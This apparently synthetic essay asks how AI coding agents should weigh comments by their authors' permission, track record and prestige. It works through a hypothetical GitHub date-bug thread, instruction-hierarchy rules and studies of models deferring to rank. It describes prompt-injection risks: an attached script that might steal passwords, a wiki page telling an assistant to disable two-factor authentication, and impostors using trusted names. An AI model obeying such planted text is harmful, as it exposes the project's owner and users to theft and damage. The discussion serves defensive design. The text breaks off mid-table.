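# Should AI agents weigh instructions by the social standing of their author?

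## What an agent reads and who writes it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by reading text and using tools to search and edit files, run programs and post comments. Somebody gives the agent its task, but much of the text it reads while working comes from other people. Open source software is a good example, because developers discuss bugs in public and almost anyone can join in.

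In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a small open source library reads dates from spreadsheet files, and for users in some time zones the dates come out a day early. The project's owner tells a coding agent to read the discussion thread about the bug and fix the bug. The thread has five comments. In one, the owner asks for a fix that keeps the names of the library's functions, since other people's programs depend on them. A famous engineer who has never worked on the project suggests discarding the date code and rebuilding on a different library, which would change those names. A regular contributor posts a six-line fix and says it passes the project's tests. Someone using an account opened that week reports that dates from one older spreadsheet program are still wrong with the fix in place, and attaches a script as proof. The last comment comes from another agent, operated by someone outside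 the project, which calls the bug a duplicate of an older one and asks for the thread to be closed.

The owner is this agent's principal, meaning a person or organisation whose instructions the agent should act on. The other four authors are not principals, but the agent can hardly do the job without them, because the fix, the evidence against it and the possible duplicate all come from people who have no say over the project. Ignoring everyone but the owner is therefore a poor answer, and so is obeying everyone. A better approach depends on how such a project works and on what information about an author's identity remains when the text reaches the model.

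### Issues, pull requests and maintainers

GitHub is a website where programmers keep and discuss code. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and their history. People report bugs and suggest ideas in issues, which GitHub describes as a way to plan, discuss and track work. Each issue, including the thread about the dates, has a title, a description and a list of comments. By default, anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue in a public repository, according to Imperial College London's *Using GitHub Issues*.

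Changing the code is harder. GitHub's *Pull requests* defines a pull request as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. In the arrangement that best suits open source, a stranger copies the repository (a "fork"), edits the copy without asking anyone, and then opens a pull request. Reviewers see the discussion, the changed lines and the results of automated tests together. If they accept the change, someone merges it into the project's code.

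That someone is usually a maintainer. Open Source Guides' *Why contribute to open source?*, part of a set of handbooks that GitHub created, describes maintainers as the contributors who drive a project's direction and manage its organisation. The owner has administrative control and may also be a maintainer. Contributors are everyone who has given something back to the project, and community members are the people who use the software and may comment on it. GeoNode's *Contributing to Open Source on GitHub*, a guide from an open source mapping project, defines maintainers more technically as people with write access, who can change the repository directly, and contributors as people who have had a pull request merged. Being a contributor doesn't give someone write access, so even a person with fifty merged changes still has to ask for the next one to be merged.

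Agents have joined this system through the same channels as people. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the company's coding agent can fix bugs, update documentation and resolve conflicts between edits. It works on a separate branch of the code and opens a pull request at the end. A person can start it by assigning it an issue or mentioning it in a pull request comment. An automation can also start it whenever an issue opens, so the agent may well read the issue before any maintainer does.

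### From the thread to the model

A person who opens the thread sees names, profile pictures and perhaps a badge next to the owner's comment, but a model receives only what its harness passes on. The harness is the software around a model that gathers its input, marks where each part came from and runs its tools. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its agents, the harness first combines the task from an issue or comment with other relevant context into a prompt and sends it to the model. When someone assigns an issue to the agent, GitHub sends the title, the description, the existing comments and any extra instructions from that person, but not comments added to the issue later. GitHub also holds back comments from people without write access, so in the date case its agent would probably see the owner's comment but not the other four.

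Many harnesses have no rule for weighing text by its author. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a review thread in which a random account posts an off-topic remark. A maintainer deletes the remark and moves on. According to GitHub Next, most agents give equal weight to every comment, issue and pull request description.

Information about authors is available to the harness. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for issue comments* documents the interface through which programs fetch comments. Its sample record, for a comment that reads "Me too", also includes the author's login name, the type of account, a link to the account's followers and the author's association with the repository. The harness can turn any of this into an author label, which is information that the surrounding software attaches to a text about who wrote it. (A signature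 typed into the comment is not an author label, because anyone can type one.) But the harness can also paste in only the five comment bodies, in which case the model receives no author labels.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a model's input as a single continuous stream of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Everything the harness passes on goes into that stream, including system instructions, the user's questions, retrieved pages and the model's own earlier reasoning. Role tags divide it up. For instance, the example code that OpenAI supplies with its formatting software takes a system message, a developer message with the instruction to talk like a pirate and a greeting from the user, and turns them into one list of tokens.

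System and developer messages generally carry standing instructions from the companies that supply the model and build the product. User messages carry requests from the person the agent works for, and tool messages carry what the tools return, such as files, web pages or issue threads. Each role tag also implies how to treat the text inside it. Ye and colleagues interpret user text as coming from outside and needing a response, and tool text as something a model should take into account but never obey. They found that models do not track the tags reliably and often rely on how a passage sounds instead.

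Even a model that tracked roles perfectly would learn little about who wrote each comment in the date thread. The thread arrives inside a user message or as tool output, depending on the harness, and either way all five comments share one role. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this a bottleneck in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*. Models learn fewer than five levels of authority during training, and everything inside one type of message has the same authority. Their example is a group chat in which messages from administrators, moderators and ordinary members all reach the model as "user".

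### Instructions and information

Zhang and colleagues define an instruction as the smallest unit of natural language command that influences a model's behaviour. One message can contain several, so "translate to English; keep it concise" counts as two. Information is text that an agent uses as evidence without carrying it out. The new account's comment in the date thread contains both information (a report that certain dates still come out wrong) and an instruction (a request to run a script).

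Grammar is a bad guide to whether a message is an instruction or information. Kariyappa and Suh (2026) give an example in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*. A company's system prompt forbids an agent to share project details with outsiders. An outsider then emails to ask when the company will release its next model. If the user has asked for a summary of new emails, the email is information, and the agent should report that somebody asked. If the user has asked the agent to respond to new emails, the same words imply an instruction to send the release date, which conflicts with the company's ban. Kariyappa and Suh therefore give every message *m* an instruction component and a data component, and make both depend on the whole context *C* in which the message appears.

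The agent's task also determines how it treats the comment from the other agent. An agent summarising the discussion would mention the request to close the thread, while an agent clearing up outstanding requests would consider doing it. The task the owner actually set, to read the thread and fix the bug, falls between these. The agent has to work out from the thread what counts as fixed and which approach to take, and the owner didn't say whose views on that matter.

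Developers deal with clashes through an instruction hierarchy, a rule for which instruction a model follows when instructions from different sources conflict. Kariyappa and Suh rank system messages above user messages, then conversation history, then tool output. An instruction stays active unless a conflicting instruction from a higher level overrides it. If *I(C)* is the set of all instructions in the context, the active set is

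*A(C)* = { *i* in *I(C)* : no *j* in *I(C)* both conflicts with *i* and has a higher level than *i* }

In the date thread, the owner wants to keep the function names and the famous engineer's plan would change them. If the thread arrives as tool output and the task turns its comments into instructions, both comments are at tool level. Neither outranks the other and both stay active, so the rule doesn't settle the conflict. If the owner had typed the same sentence into the task message, the change of channel alone would have made it a user instruction, and it would have overridden the engineer's plan.

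Some rule has to break the tie, and an arbitrary one can do harm. In the test prompts that Zhang and colleagues wrote, the later of two conflicting instructions with equal privilege wins. That makes sense when one person revises a request, but in a public thread it lets whoever comments last decide, which here is the other agent asking to close the discussion. Zhang and colleagues propose a better method for the general case, in which the harness tags each instruction with its own privilege number, using as many levels as the setting needs. But they take the numbers as given and leave the developer of the model or application to set the rules behind them. This leaves open which attributes of an author should raise or lower the number.

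The stakes are higher when a hostile author uses prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent takes it as an instruction. The new account's script may be an honest demonstration of the bug, or it may copy the owner's passwords to a stranger's server. "Run this to see the problem" reads the same in both cases. Knowing who wrote it would help only if the agent weighs the right facts about the author.

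### Permission, track record and prestige

An author's standing is their position as others see it. It has three parts with quite different functions, though people usually take it in as a single impression.

Permission is a right to direct the work, and it has to come from whoever is responsible for that work. In the date thread, the owner has it. Software can often check permission directly. For example, Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* explains that only users with write access can set GitHub's agent to work. Someone with permission can still be wrong. The owner may decide that the function names stay, and may still be mistaken about what causes the bug.

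An author's track record is the observed quality of their past work. The regular contributor's earlier fixes worked, which is a reason to expect this one to work and to try it before something untested. A track record can be stronger or weaker, and it applies mostly to similar work, so good work on date handling is weak evidence about network security. It also doesn't give the author the right to decide anything.

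Prestige is fame, title, followers or affiliation, whether or not they are relevant to the matter at hand. The famous engineer's prestige may come from excellent work, and if that work involved parsing dates, it also counts as track record. But a follower count doesn't show whether the engineer studied the bug for a day or for ten seconds.

GitHub's own labels blur two of these and leave out the third. The association field in a comment's record takes one value from a list that GitHub publishes. "Owner", "member" and "collaborator" (someone the project has invited) describe a relationship that usually goes with permission. "Contributor", "first-time contributor" and "first-timer" describe whether the author has committed code before, which is a thin kind of track record with nothing in it about quality. No value stands for fame. For the date thread the result would look roughly like this:

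| Author | Permission | Track record in the project | Prestige | Likely GitHub label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project owner | Yes | Long | Little | Owner |
| Famous engineer | No | None | High | None |
| Regular contributor | No | Good | Little | Contributor |
| New account | No | None | None | None |
| Other agent | No | Unknown | None | None |

If a harness passed on only this field, the famous engineer, the new account and the other agent would look identical. That would lose useful information only if an author's prestige helps the agent judge instructions.

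A text can also gain standing without its author gaining any. GitHub Next assigns each item a trust level based on its author's relationship to the project and whether a maintainer has endorsed it. If the owner approves the new account's bug report, the report gains weight, but the account still has no permission to direct anything.

Each part of standing raises a different question for an agent. With permission, the question is which of the owner's statements bind the agent, on what subjects, and whether it matters that they appear in a thread instead of the task message. AI developers' published rules on whose instructions count settle some of this. With track record, the question is how much a good history should raise an agent's confidence in a claim it could also check itself, and how the agent should treat a newcomer who has no history but is right about the bug. With prestige, the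 question is whether fame should change anything once the agent knows an author's permission and track record.

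## Deciding what an author's standing should change

An author's standing could affect whether an agent has to carry out an instruction, how far it believes a claim, how soon it reads a text, and how much it checks before acting. In ordinary life, standing often affects some of these but not others. For example, a hospital pharmacist reads a senior doctor's prescription straight away and usually assumes that it is right, but still checks the dose, and wouldn't take the doctor's orders about how to run the pharmacy.

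Permission, track record and prestige justify different effects, roughly as follows:

| | Does an instruction bind? | How far to believe a claim | How soon to read it | How much to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Yes, within its limits | Only as a rough sign of track record | Early, because it may change the task | Check that the author is genuine |
| Track record | No | Yes, on similar matters | Early, if time is short | Depends on the stakes as well |
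| Prestige | No | Slightly, if the track record is unknown | Little reason | No reason to check less |

### Whose instructions bind the agent

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company's models should behave, gives every instruction a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. Below them are system rules from OpenAI, instructions from the developer who built the application, instructions from the user, and guidelines that a model may drop if the context suggests it. The lowest level, "No Authority", covers tool results, quoted text, attachments and the model's own earlier messages.

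A model following these rules first collects the instructions in the Model Spec and in the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. It treats instructions found anywhere else as information. It then discards any collected instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one, that a later message at the same level replaces, or that looks like a mistake.

But someone with authority can give a text part of that authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's developer pastes in a customer's preferences and tells the model to use them for style only. The preferences ask for a thank-you at the end of every message and for any shipping discount the customer requests. The model should include the thank-you but refuse a request for free shipping.

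People also delegate without saying so. Someone who asks a coding assistant to build a feature expects it to follow the project's README and AGENTS.md, a file of directions for coding agents. OpenAI therefore asks its models to use judgement about instructions in tool results. A model should ignore clearly irrelevant instructions and follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk. If the user might have intended an instruction but following it could do serious damage, the model should ask. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently. It should also consider how much the user knows about and controls the source. An AGENTS.md file in the project's directory deserves more trust than a "stuff.txt" in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

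OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the chain of command now falls under faithfulness to human intent, alongside new guidance on using context such as conversations and memories to work out what people want. Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found that the hierarchy "remains fundamentally unchanged". OpenAI now names manipulation by third parties as one of three sources of risk.

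Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar default. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) defines Claude's principals as Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the people who use those products. Claude should treat instructions as information when they come from anyone or anything else, including other people in a conversation, other AI agents, documents, search results and tool outputs. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't simply carry them out, but should take their presence into account when deciding how to do what the user wants.

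Askell and colleagues say that whether someone is a principal depends on their role in the conversation, so one AI agent can be another's user. They also allow different users to have authority over different things, such as a project's design and its resources. If an agent relays an approval it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved the action, not as the approval itself. Claude should also be sceptical of appeals to special authority or urgency.

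Under these rules, if the date thread arrives as tool output, the owner's comment about function names has no authority of its own, even though the owner is the agent's principal. The agent should still keep the names, provided the harness can show that the owner wrote the comment, because the owner told the agent to read the thread and fix the bug, and the comment is relevant, carries little risk and is excellent evidence of what the owner wants. If the same account asked the agent to publish the project's passwords, the agent should stop and check with the owner through another channel. OpenAI treats a compromised company wiki the same way. Although the user has told the assistant to follow the page, the assistant should still question an instruction there to switch off two-factor authentication.

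Permission also covers only some things. Suppose that the regular contributor, rather than the project owner, had set the agent to work. The owner would no longer be the agent's principal but would still decide what goes into the project. The agent would have a good reason to keep the function names, because the owner would reject a pull request that changed them. But it would not have to obey the owner about how to spend the contributor's money.

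Neither document has a separate level for fame or past accuracy, so the famous engineer's plan and the new account's request to run a script both count as information rather than instructions.

Models don't always follow these rules. In tests by OpenAI, compliance with the Model Spec as a whole rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI still says its production models fall short of the new version. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers on system-level instructions and found contradictory claims about what such instructions achieve. Some papers report that models follow values built in by their developers, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values that users define. A project that writes its own ranking of authors into a prompt therefore can't assume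 that the model will apply it.

### How far to believe a claim

Unlike an instruction, which either binds an agent or doesn't, a belief can be held to different degrees. Philosophers call what people learn from being told "testimony", and they disagree about where trust in it should start. David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), held that a report deserves belief because experience shows that reports of its kind usually match the facts. Thomas Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), thought that people naturally and properly begin by trusting what others tell them, and learn from experience when to doubt.

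In *Testimony* (1992), C. A. J. Coady objected to Hume's view on the grounds that nobody has checked more than a small part of what they have been told, and most checking relies on more testimony. Elizabeth Fricker replied in *Against Gullibility* (1994) that a listener doesn't have to justify testimony in general, only assess whether the particular speaker is sincere and competent on the subject. Her standard suits an agent in a public thread better than Reid's does. Trust by default works well among people who mostly tell the truth, but anyone with an account can write a comment designed to exploit an agent that trusts by default.

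Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. Goldman considers the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias and past success, and suggests that past success may be the best evidence available. He is more careful about agreement, because a thousand followers who would believe whatever a guru said add nothing to the guru's own word. The famous engineer's follower count has this problem, since most followers have never tested the engineer's views on date parsing.

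Fame can still be a clue when an agent knows nothing else, because some people become famous by doing good work. Once the agent knows the work, the clue should mostly drop out. If *R* means that a claim is right, *T* is the author's track record on similar matters and *F* is the author's fame, then fame adds nothing when

*P(R | T, F) = P(R | T)*

The same goes for permission. Maintainers tend to know their code, so the title "maintainer" is a reasonable sign of a good record, but an agent that can see how often this maintainer has been right should use that instead. The equation won't hold exactly in practice, because records are patchy and a prize or job title may reflect work that the agent can't see. But anyone who still wants fame to count after that has to explain what it adds.

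An agent could also ignore names and judge each comment on its content. This works well for claims the agent can test, such as the regular contributor's statement that a fix passes the project's tests. But if someone reports that "this crashed on a customer's machine and I can't share the file", most of the evidence is the author's honesty and competence. The case for weighing authors is therefore weakest when the agent has good tools for checking claims.

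Accountability is another reason to weigh an author's standing. Richard Moran argued in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that a person who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and so offers more than evidence. A regular contributor who vouches for a fix will have to answer for it later, while the owner of a throwaway account can walk away. This reason no longer holds if a stranger can use the contributor's name, and the more an agent relies on names, the more an attacker gains by stealing one. Easy impersonation is therefore a good argument only against giving weight to unverified names.

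Even a very reliable author's word shouldn't replace the agent's own judgement. Linda Zagzebski defended something close to replacement for people in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). If an expert is much more likely to be right, a layperson who blends the expert's view with their own reasons will tend to do worse than one who simply adopts it. Jennifer Lackey replied in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) that someone who has set all their own reasons aside can't notice when the expert says something outrageous. She would treat experts as advisers. Lackey's view seems clearly better for an agent that can run the code, because the agent often has evidence the expert never saw.

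### A bug report from a maintainer and from a newcomer

An agent can use Bayes' rule to combine an author's record with a test result. Suppose that 90% of bug reports from maintainers are right, compared with 10% of those from newcomers, and that the agent has a test that is positive for 95% of real bugs and 5% of false ones. A positive result is then 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as likely for a real bug as for a false one.

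The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that the report is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Each positive test multiplies the odds by 19, and each negative test divides them by 19. The maintainer's report starts at odds of 9 to 1, and one positive test raises them to 171 to 1, a probability of about 0.99. The newcomer's report starts at 1 to 9 and rises to 19 to 9, a probability of about 0.68. A second independent positive test raises the newcomer's odds to 361 to 9, a probability of about 0.98.

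| Evidence | Maintainer's report | Newcomer's report |
|---|---|---|
| The report alone | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| One negative test | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| One positive test | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Two positive tests | 0.9997 | 0.98 |

The maintainer's starting odds are 81 times the newcomer's, but two positive test results make the newcomer's report more credible than the maintainer's with none. A single negative result also leaves the maintainer's report more likely wrong than right. An agent that still preferred the maintainer's word after such results would clearly be mistaken.

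The second test has to be independent of the first. Running the same script twice mostly repeats the same errors, and if the second run is certain to agree with the first, the newcomer's report stays at 0.68. Who wrote the test matters too. The new account in the date thread attached its own script, and if that script prints "wrong date" whatever the library does, a positive result is no evidence that the report is real. The agent should read the script and write its own test from the description, or at least run the script somewhere isolated.

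The starting figures also need a source. The 0.9 and 0.1 are the track records of two groups, although the groups are labeled by role and length of stay. These figures will be wrong for many individuals, and a project that has never counted its reports doesn't know them.

### When a low starting figure is unjust

A newcomer starts at 0.1 even when they are right, and Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) is the best-known account of why that might wrong them. Fricker defines testimonial injustice as a hearer giving a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the speaker's identity. Her main example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom a white jury convicts against the evidence. Robinson loses his freedom, and the jury also insults him by refusing to treat him as someone who could know what happened.

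Not every low estimate fits the definition. Fricker doesn't count an honest and reasonable misjudgement as an injustice, and she takes prejudice to involve resistance to evidence. An agent isn't resisting evidence if it gives a report a 0.1 probability of being right because nine in ten such reports have been wrong, then raises that to 0.68 after a positive test. Never opening the report, or demanding four positive tests where two would do, comes much closer to resisting evidence.

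People with new accounts aren't a random sample. If some groups have had fewer chances to build a record, giving newcomers less weight affects those groups more, even when the agent doesn't consider group membership. Profile pictures, names and employers can bring identity in more directly. Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions* (2012) that individual listeners can't correct this kind of unfairness by being more careful, and that institutions have to change how they gather and assess what people say. This seems even more true of agents, because copies of one model may repeat the same bias in thousands of projects, while human reviewers make different mistakes.

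Too much credibility can also be a problem. Fricker thought an excess doesn't usually wrong the person who receives it in the way a deficit does. José Medina replied in *The Relevance of Credibility Excess in a Proportional View of Epistemic Injustice* (2011) that people judge credibility by comparison. If the famous engineer says the dates are now right and the user with the new account says they are still wrong, an agent that believes the engineer more because of fame has to believe the other user less.

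Fricker's remedy is for listeners to notice possible prejudice and adjust their estimate upwards. An agent could do this for all newcomers, but it would gain little and would overrate the many reports that are wrong. Doubling the starting figure to 0.2 gives 0.83 after one positive test, while leaving it at 0.1 gives 0.98 after two positive tests. When a test takes seconds, the newcomer gains more from a second test than from a higher starting figure.

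### How much to check

It seems natural to check strangers thoroughly and wave maintainers through. The numbers above don't support that as a general rule.

Suppose that fixing a real bug saves users 100 hours and that acting on a false report wastes 100 hours. Without a test, the agent should act on the maintainer's report, for an expected gain of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 hours, and leave the newcomer's report alone, for a gain of zero. With one test, and acting only if it comes out positive, the expected gains are:

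- Maintainer: 0.9 × 0.95 × 100 − 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 85 hours
- Newcomer: 0.1 × 0.95 × 100 − 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 5 hours

The test gains the agent 5 hours in both cases by keeping it from acting on some of the maintainer's mistakes and from missing some of the newcomer's discoveries. If the test takes a few minutes, the agent should run it on both reports.

Now suppose mistakes are more harmful, and acting on a false report wastes 300 hours, perhaps because the "fix" would corrupt people's spreadsheets. Acting on the maintainer's untested report now gains 60 hours on average, and testing it first raises that to 84. One test of the newcomer's report adds nothing, because even a positive result leaves a 32% chance of a 300-hour mistake, so the agent still shouldn't act. Running two tests and acting only if both are positive gains about 8 hours. Surprisingly, the most valuable single test is therefore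 the one on the maintainer's report, because the agent would otherwise have acted on that report without testing it.

A good track record justifies less checking when testing takes a lot of time or money and mistakes are easy to reverse. Permission to instruct the agent doesn't justify less checking on its own, but it is a reason to check identity, since an impostor posing as the owner can give the agent orders as well as mislead it. A track record is always a better reason than prestige for checking less.

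### Who gets read first

The order in which an agent reads comments matters in a project with thousands of open issues, where somebody pays for every page it reads and a harness may cut off the input at a limit. Order hardly matters with five comments, because the agent can read them all before acting.

An agent has good reason to read a message early if its author has authority over the work. If the owner has said that the function names must stay, an agent that finds out after designing a fix has wasted its effort. When nothing else separates the remaining messages, it is reasonable to start with those from authors with good track records, since their reports are more likely to be useful. But an agent can see some evidence without reading a report in full, so a newcomer's report with a short reproducible example may deserve to be read before a regular contributor's vague complaint.

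Robert Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) drew on interviews with Nobel laureates and other material to show that eminent scientists get disproportionate credit when they collaborate with lesser-known colleagues or when both make the same discovery independently. Merton also saw an advantage in this, because scientists can't read everything and a famous name helps an important result reach them quickly.

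The advantage is smaller for an agent, which can skim far more than a person. But the drawback remains. An author whom nobody reads can't build a track record, so sorting the queue by record tends to reinforce the existing ranking, and the project may lose good contributors as well as good reports. A project can limit this by having the agent read a share of newcomers' reports in random order. The project would also learn whether its 0.1 is still accurate.

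### Why being right doesn't confer a right to command

Suppose two tests have raised the probability that the new account's report is true to 0.98, and the same account now writes "rename the date functions". The agent can't apply Bayes' rule to this command, because a command is neither true nor false. The agent can turn it into a claim, such as "renaming the functions would prevent this bug from coming back", and may become almost certain that the claim is true. But that wouldn't settle whether the owner wants the change or who gets to decide.

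Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) gives the standard account of practical authority, the authority to direct what people do. An expert's statement is a reason to believe something, while a legitimate directive is a reason to act, whatever the merits of what it requires. The directive also replaces some of the reasons the person would otherwise have weighed. The owner's decision on function names is a directive of this kind, so the agent has a reason to follow it even if it doesn't find the decision wise.

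Raz's theory also supplies the best argument for the other side. He holds that a person normally has legitimate authority over someone who would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying that person's directives than by deciding alone. An agent might well fix more bugs by obeying the famous engineer than by thinking for itself. On this test, the engineer seems to acquire authority just by being skilled.

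Stephen Darwall answered in *Authority and Reasons* (2010) that this confuses wise deference with obligation. It may be foolish to ignore an excellent adviser, but the adviser can't demand obedience or complain of having been disobeyed. Raz himself limits the test to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself, and how to run a project is largely the owner's to decide, even badly. An agent also works on the owner's behalf, so taking orders from whoever seems most competent would mean replacing its principal without asking.

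The drawback is that an agent may follow an owner who is wrong while a newcomer with the right answer waits. OpenAI addresses this by comparing the model to a conscientious employee, who objects politely to a bad instruction but respects the final decision, though the root rules still forbid serious harm. In the date thread, the agent can act on the new account's bug report at once, because the owner asked for the bug to be fixed and the report shows that it isn't. If the only good fix requires renaming a function, the agent should show the owner the test results and ask first.

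## How models already respond to rank and reputation

A model may respond to an author's standing even if nobody designed it to. Models learn from human writing, in which staff usually do what the chief executive asks and readers usually trust a scientific journal over a blog. In the date thread, the famous engineer's name could affect whether the agent carries out the plan to replace the date library, whether it believes what the engineer says about the bug, and which of the five comments it considers worth acting on. Researchers have measured these three outcomes separately, and a strong effect on one is poor evidence of a strong effect on the others.

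### Following the higher-ranked instruction

In *Control Illusion*, the best-known experiment on instructions, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of instructions that no single reply can satisfy, such as to write at least ten sentences and fewer than five, or to use only English and only French. A program can check which instruction a reply satisfies. They combined six such pairs with 100 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, and ran each combination again with the two instructions swapped, for a total of 1,200 prompts.

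In the main experiment, the system message contained one instruction and the user message contained a conflicting one. The system message should have taken priority, but six models from 2024 followed it in only 10% to 46% of replies on average. Without a conflict, they followed the same kinds of instruction 75% to 91% of the time.

Geng and colleagues then put both instructions into a single user message and gave them sources of different standing:

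- A CEO requires one thing and an intern requires the other.
- A peer-reviewed paper in *Nature* recommends one thing and a personal blog post recommends the other.
- Over 90% of professionals in a survey report doing one thing and a single participant reports doing the other.

All three models in this part of the study followed the instruction from the higher-standing source more often than they had followed the system message. GPT-4o-mini followed the system message 43% of the time, the CEO 56%, *Nature* 58% and the majority 62%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, followed the system message 10% of the time and the higher-standing sources between 34% and 47%. Geng and colleagues conclude that models defer more reliably to familiar kinds of authority than to role tags.

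That comparison makes the models look more deferential than they were. A model unaffected by rank that satisfied exactly one of the two instructions in 70% of its replies would follow the CEO in about 35% of replies and the intern in another 35%. Qwen followed the CEO at almost exactly that rate. Its low score for the system message mostly shows that it favoured the user message, and that preference can't affect the result when both instructions are in the user message.

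An appendix to *Control Illusion* compares the CEO with the intern to test whether rank matters. Each figure is the percentage of replies that followed the higher-standing person's instruction, counting only replies that followed exactly one of the two. A model that ignores standing should score about 50%. Each cell has two numbers, one for each ordering that Geng and colleagues tried.

| Model | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over one person |
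|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54%, 54% | 54%, 61% | 64%, 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41%, 23% | 44%, 30% | 86%, 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72%, 68% | 73%, 73% | 88%, 68% |

Only GPT-4o-mini clearly preferred the CEO. Qwen showed almost no preference, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the intern about twice as often as the CEO. The majority had a stronger effect on all three models, but Claude's result depended heavily on the order of the instructions, because it tended to follow whichever came last.

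Preferring the CEO's instruction wouldn't break any rule, because both instructions arrive in the user's own message and so have the same level in the instruction hierarchy. A user who mentions that the CEO wants ten sentences presumably wants ten sentences. The experiment measures what a model does when the hierarchy doesn't rank the instructions, as with the owner's request and the engineer's plan in the date thread. The title "CEO" at least suggests that its holder is allowed to give the instruction. A preference for *Nature* is harder to defend, because a scientific journal's reputation is irrelevant to whether a travel blog should be in French.

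### Influence on the first word of a reply

In a larger follow-up, *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) built 120,000 prompts of this kind and used them to look inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that the earlier work had also tested. The model followed the majority's instruction over the single participant's 71% of the time, but followed the system message over the user message just 6.5% of the time.

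These are not obedience rates. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. Part of each score comes from the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the current position, so it is possible to add up how much each earlier word contributed through them. Zeng did this for the first token of each reply. If *C*₁ is the total contribution from the words of the higher-ranked instruction and *C*₂ the total from the lower-ranked one, the higher-ranked instruction's share is

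*S*₁ = *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂)

and *S*₂ is the rest. The majority's instruction had at least as large a share as the single participant's in 71% of prompts, and the system message had at least as large a share as the user message in 6.5%.

The first token can show whether a reply will be in English or French, because a reply that opens with "Je" will probably continue in French, but it shows very little about whether the reply will have ten sentences or four. The system message's low figure may also be partly due to its distance from the reply, since it always comes before the user message.

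Zeng also trained simple classifiers on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading the prompt, to predict which instruction its reply would follow. The classifiers worked well for every kind of conflict. The patterns that predicted the outcome were similar for CEOs, journals and majorities, but they had little in common with the patterns for conflicts between system and user messages. Training a model to respect role tags may therefore do little to change its response to rank.

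Llama's actual obedience was lower than 71%. A year later, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the same pairs in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* and found that Llama-3.1-8B followed the majority in 44% of replies to short prompts and 60% of replies to longer, more detailed ones. It followed the CEO in 42% and 51%, respectively.

Zeng and colleagues also changed these rates without retraining the model. As a model reads a prompt, it stores a set of numbers for every token, which it uses when generating text. Their method finds the attention heads through which one instruction dominates the other, then scales the stored numbers down for the dominant instruction and up for the other. On short prompts, this cut obedience to the CEO from 42% to 15%. A developer with access to the model's internals can therefore reduce the effect of rank, but 15% is probably an overcorrection,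 because a model indifferent to rank would follow the CEO and the intern equally often.

All the models in these three studies date from 2024, even those that Zeng and colleagues tested in 2026. OpenAI's newer models follow its Model Spec better overall, but we can't tell from that how they treat a CEO and an intern in the same message. The three studies are useful mainly as history and as examples of how easily a measure of obedience can mislead.

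### Seniority between two agents

One author in the date thread is another agent, and agents may defer to each other too. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) tested this by adapting a 1972 experiment by the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues. Berger's team told Air Force personnel that a partner held a higher or lower rank, then asked them to judge whether rectangles contained more black or more white. The partner's rank affected how often people gave way, even though military rank has nothing to do with judging rectangles.

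In Barkett's version, two models each rate the same film review from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). Each then sees the other's status and both ratings, and may revise its own rating. A model counts as deferring if it moves its rating towards its partner's.

In a pilot, Barkett signalled the models' status only through credentials, such as a PhD and 18 years of experience. The lower-status model deferred 6 percentage points more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.23). In the full experiment, Barkett called one model the senior expert and team leader, called the other a junior trainee, and stated whose judgement took precedence. With two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, the junior deferred in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%, a gap of 35 points. When the two had equal status, they deferred in 44% and 43% of trials.

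Barkett argues that credentials are information about a partner, while a statement about precedence is an instruction. This seems right, since the prompt specified whose judgement counted and the model followed it, which is much closer to respecting permission than to deferring to prestige. The pilot is weak evidence that credentials have no effect, though, because a 6-point gap that fails a significance test may still be real.

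Barkett also paired GPT-4.1-nano with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model, under four sets of labels:

| Labels | GPT-4.1-nano deferred | GPT-3.5-turbo deferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano senior, GPT-3.5-turbo junior | 37% | 78% |
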